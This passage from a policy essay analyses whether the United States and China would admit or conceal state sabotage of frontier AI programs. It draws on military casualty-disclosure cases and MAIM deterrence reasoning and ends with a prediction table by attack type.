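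The department may have delayed disclosure for security reasons, since it had to clean its networks first. Embarrassment could also have contributed, because CHDS quotes Lynn as saying that until then "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated". The disclosure also came at a convenient time for the department, which had just created Cyber Command and was preparing a cyber strategy. The breach helped show why both were necessary. The United States took two years to admit that an enemy had got into its networks, and it might take longer to admit sabotage.

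The next example is a publicly known attack. In January 2020 Iran fired more than a dozen ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, including al-Asad, after the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani. President Trump said that "no Americans were harmed", and his defence secretary also reported no casualties, according to RFE/RL (2020). Days later the military reported 11 injured. Fortune's *50 U.S. service members suffered brain injuries in Iran strike* (2020) reports that the count then rose to 34, and to 50 by 28 January. By 10 February it had reached 109, all of them cases of what the Defense Department called mild traumatic brain injury.

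The first statements may have been honest, since doctors can take days to diagnose a concussion. Officials also lacked an accurate count of injuries. Military rules required a medical examination for anyone within 50 metres of a blast, even without symptoms, but the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Traumatic Brain Injuries in the U.S. Central Command* (2021) found that the command responsible for the Middle East had not tracked or reported such people as required, partly because its units found the command's regulation unclear.

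Ignorance explains only part of what followed. On 22 January Trump said that he did not consider the troops' injuries very serious and that he had heard they "had headaches". Soldiers later told CBS News that they had felt pressure to play down their injuries to avoid further escalation with Iran and undercutting the president. DW's *Pentagon admits 109 brain injuries in Iran attack* (2020) describes the early understatement as an apparent attempt to defuse tensions. This supports Carson's theory, although a wish to protect the president from embarrassment would have led to the same behaviour. Still, the Pentagon published the rising totals itself and made most of the correction within five weeks.

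The government was less open during the war with Iran in 2026. A Washington Post analysis found damage to 228 structures and pieces of equipment at American military sites by mid-April, far more than officials had acknowledged. In one week in July, three Iranian strikes in Jordan injured dozens of American troops and damaged several helicopters. The Pentagon did not disclose them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon withheld dozens of U.S. military injuries in Iran war* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. One official asked why the Pentagon would release information that could help Iran aim its missiles. A Pentagon spokesman called the report "baseless and malicious", according to The Intercept (2026).

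The concern that disclosure would help Iran aim is more convincing for the injuries than for the buildings, because Iran could not count the wounded from satellite images. Iran had been publishing detailed images of the bases since the start of the war. The Post confirmed 109 of them and found no sign that Iran had manipulated any. Restricting commercial images therefore hid the damage more from the American public than from Iran.

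The administration's political opponents also alleged a legal motive for obscuring casualty figures. In August House Oversight Democrats (2026) complained that the Pentagon had moved casualties from after 7 July, when the United States resumed its attacks, into a vague new category. They suspected that it wanted to support the administration's claim to a fresh 60 days of fighting without authorisation from Congress.

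A fuller official account came in September, more than six months after the war began. Fortune's *The Pentagon admits that Iranian strikes damaged and destroyed hundreds of buildings* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general acknowledged damage to hundreds of buildings and other structures at bases in eight countries, and to dozens of aircraft and drones. The press had already reported much of this damage.

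In the Iran cases, officials disclosed too little at first, and soldiers, reporters, legislators or inspectors helped reveal more. Some of them could not do the same at a private AI developer. The Pentagon's inspector general examines the military, and a company's staff may have signed confidentiality agreements. Congress could summon executives to testify, but only if someone told it about possible sabotage.

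Elections could lead a president to disclose sabotage or conceal it. A president whose administration had failed to protect AI developers would have reason to stay silent, while one who wanted tougher policies toward China might welcome the publicity. The opposition would gain from exposing any cover-up. The United States often accuses foreign hackers in public, but many of its accusations against China concern stolen information. These show that it is willing to name an attacker, but they are weaker evidence that it would admit serious damage.

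### What China would gain and lose

The Chinese government could control the story more tightly than the US government could. AI Frontiers notes that leading Chinese companies have close ties to the state and must assist it at any time. An American developer might contradict the White House about an attack, but a Chinese developer would be unlikely to publish its own version. Chinese journalists would also find it harder than American ones to report what engineers told them.

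Yet China now discloses some intrusions, and its officials have already presented American AI as a threat. Martin reports that Chen Yixin, the state security minister, also criticised foreign export controls and closed-source systems in the September 2026 article that named two American models. Chen called AI an "international public good" and presented China as the open alternative. An accusation of sabotage would fit this argument well, because China could say that the United States first tried to deny it advanced technology and then attacked what it built anyway.

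Admitting that the attack had succeeded would weaken the argument. China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030. If American hackers had ruined an important model, people would ask whether China could still meet that goal and why the security services had not stopped the attack. China's earlier announcements avoided this problem by describing thefts and foiled attacks. After a partly successful attack on its AI program, China could do the same by publicising the intrusion and leaving out the failed training run.

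Chinese developers have one disadvantage in hiding damage because they publish the weights of many of their models, which lets outsiders test them. If a developer released a model weakened by sabotage, users would soon see that it performed poorly, though they would not know why. A developer that discovered the damage in time would do better to skip the release.

### Why AI might be different

Unlike the Natanz enrichment plant, a private AI developer has to keep the confidence of investors and of staff who could leave for a competitor. News of a ruined training run might lower the company's value or lead researchers to resign. Its executives could therefore want to hide an attack from their American competitors even if their government had no objection to announcing it.

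A country with a short lead also has more reason to hide a setback. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. Losing two months would remove a third of that lead, whereas a nine-month delay at Natanz was a small part of a program that had lasted decades. A competitor that learned of the setback might invest more because it thought it could catch up. Even the saboteur might not know how long its attack had delayed the program.

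But under MAIM, hiding the damage could be dangerous. The saboteur attacks because it fears that the target is about to pull ahead, and if it sees no sign of damage, it may attack again. The target would be safer if the saboteur overestimated the setback, as the Germans did at the de Havilland factory. The company, however, would want its investors to believe the setback was small. It could not easily tell the saboteur one thing and investors another, and it would probably choose to reassure its investors, especially if it expected the government to deal with any further attacks.

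Governments might also want to publicise an attack, because doing so could help them justify a national AI program, spending on guarded data centres or more control over private developers. A company that was falling behind might want to blame saboteurs. Neither would need to admit a large loss, because even a failed attack would show that the threat was real.

The owners of a frontier AI program have more reason than those of a nuclear program to hide the damage from sabotage, but they may have less reason to hide the attack itself. Downplaying the attack lets them admit it happened while hiding how much damage it did. This is most useful when outsiders already know that something happened. It is least useful after a quiet attack on a training run, when any announcement would prompt questions about how much the developer had lost.

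### What silence does to deterrence

Suppose a state corrupts a rival's training run as a warning, and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival noticed and understood. A rival that understood would slow down 60 per cent of the time, and one that did not would slow down 20 per cent of the time because of the damage. If the rival says nothing and continues at full speed, the attacker should now put the chance that the rival understood at one in three. It cannot be sure whether the rival is defying the warning or missed it.

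If the project slows down, the probability that the target noticed the warning rises to 75 per cent, so the saboteur still can't be sure. If the target always announced the attacks it detected, the saboteur would know, because silence would mean the target had missed this one. When a target is known to hide attacks, the saboteur has a reason to try something more obvious, such as destroying equipment.

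The saboteur's warning might also never reach the government it is meant to influence, because a private company finds the damage. The company may treat the problem as a technical fault, or decide by itself that no foreign state was involved, as OpenAI did after its 2023 breach.

Either government could avoid some of this confusion by speaking privately. The saboteur could admit the attack and explain what it wanted to stop, but this would give the target evidence it could publish. The target could say it had found the intrusion, but this would reveal that it had detected the saboteur's methods. If both kept the exchange secret, they would be cooperating much as the United States and the Soviet Union did over Korea.

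Tabletop exercises about AI competition, reported by MIRI, offer some support for the idea that quiet sabotage need not escalate. The American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both projects continued more slowly. Abecassis calls this a stable dynamic, though he warns that the sample is small. Players also expect sabotage, so they may recognise it sooner than engineers facing what looks like an ordinary fault.

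Real governments might be less calm. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and could easily misread what it saw. The danger would grow if developers made their systems more secure. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend solely on the threat of missiles. A state would then have no quiet way to give a warning.

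Mazarr would prefer the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programs, and to make those programs harder to disable by dispersing, concealing and protecting them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Resilience could make governments more honest, because an attack that did little damage would be less embarrassing to admit. But dispersing and concealing facilities would also make attacks easier to hide.

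A promise to retaliate can give a government reasons both to admit an attack and to hide it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that American strategy has a significant gap and recommends credible commitments to respond to theft or sabotage of AI, for example with economic sanctions. A government cannot openly impose sanctions for an attack it denies. However, once it has promised to respond, every attack it admits tests whether it will keep that promise. Officials might then prefer to hide small attacks, just as Russia's nuclear threats give it a reason to play down damage to its bombers. *AI Security Priorities* recommends keeping the detailed policy largely classified and making the public version less specific, which would give officials more freedom to disclose an attack without having to retaliate.

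### What each state would probably do

The table gives the likeliest response in peacetime, assuming that the target has discovered the sabotage.

| Attack | United States | China | Evidence that would overturn the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted training run | Silence, followed by a leak or a late and vague admission | Silence, or a later claim to have stopped an intrusion | A prompt admission of lost work that no outsider had noticed |
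| Destructive cyberattack | The company reports a failure and then an attack if customers are affected; the government may name the attacker months later | A technical failure, or an attack that China says it stopped | The United States hides for years an attack that disrupted customers, or China gives a detailed account of its losses |
| Physical strike | Admission within a day, the attacker named soon afterwards, losses understated | The same, unless the damage could pass for an accident | Either state denies an obvious strike, or quickly reveals how far it set back research |

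The predictions about physical strikes are the safest, because the target would have little choice but to admit such strikes. The American response to a destructive cyberattack is the hardest to predict, because the government might have its own reasons to publicise an attack that the targeted company wanted to hide.

Dated internal records would be the best test of the predictions that the victim would stay silent. They could show whether a developer had identified the attack and chosen not to announce it, or had spent months treating it as a bug.

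Open war would change some of the predictions. A government already fighting the attacker would risk less by naming it, but would have more reason to hide the damage so that the enemy could not improve its aim. If the United States promptly gave a complete account of a wartime strike on a data centre, that would be evidence against the prediction that it would hide the damage, especially after the Pentagon's silence about the attacks in Jordan.

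The predictions for the United States also depend on its leading AI developers remaining private. If the government took them over, it would no longer have to worry about investors, but it could classify news of an attack and punish staff who leaked it. American disclosures would then probably become slower and more like China's. This prediction would be wrong if a government-run laboratory reported damaging sabotage sooner than private developers reported comparable attacks.
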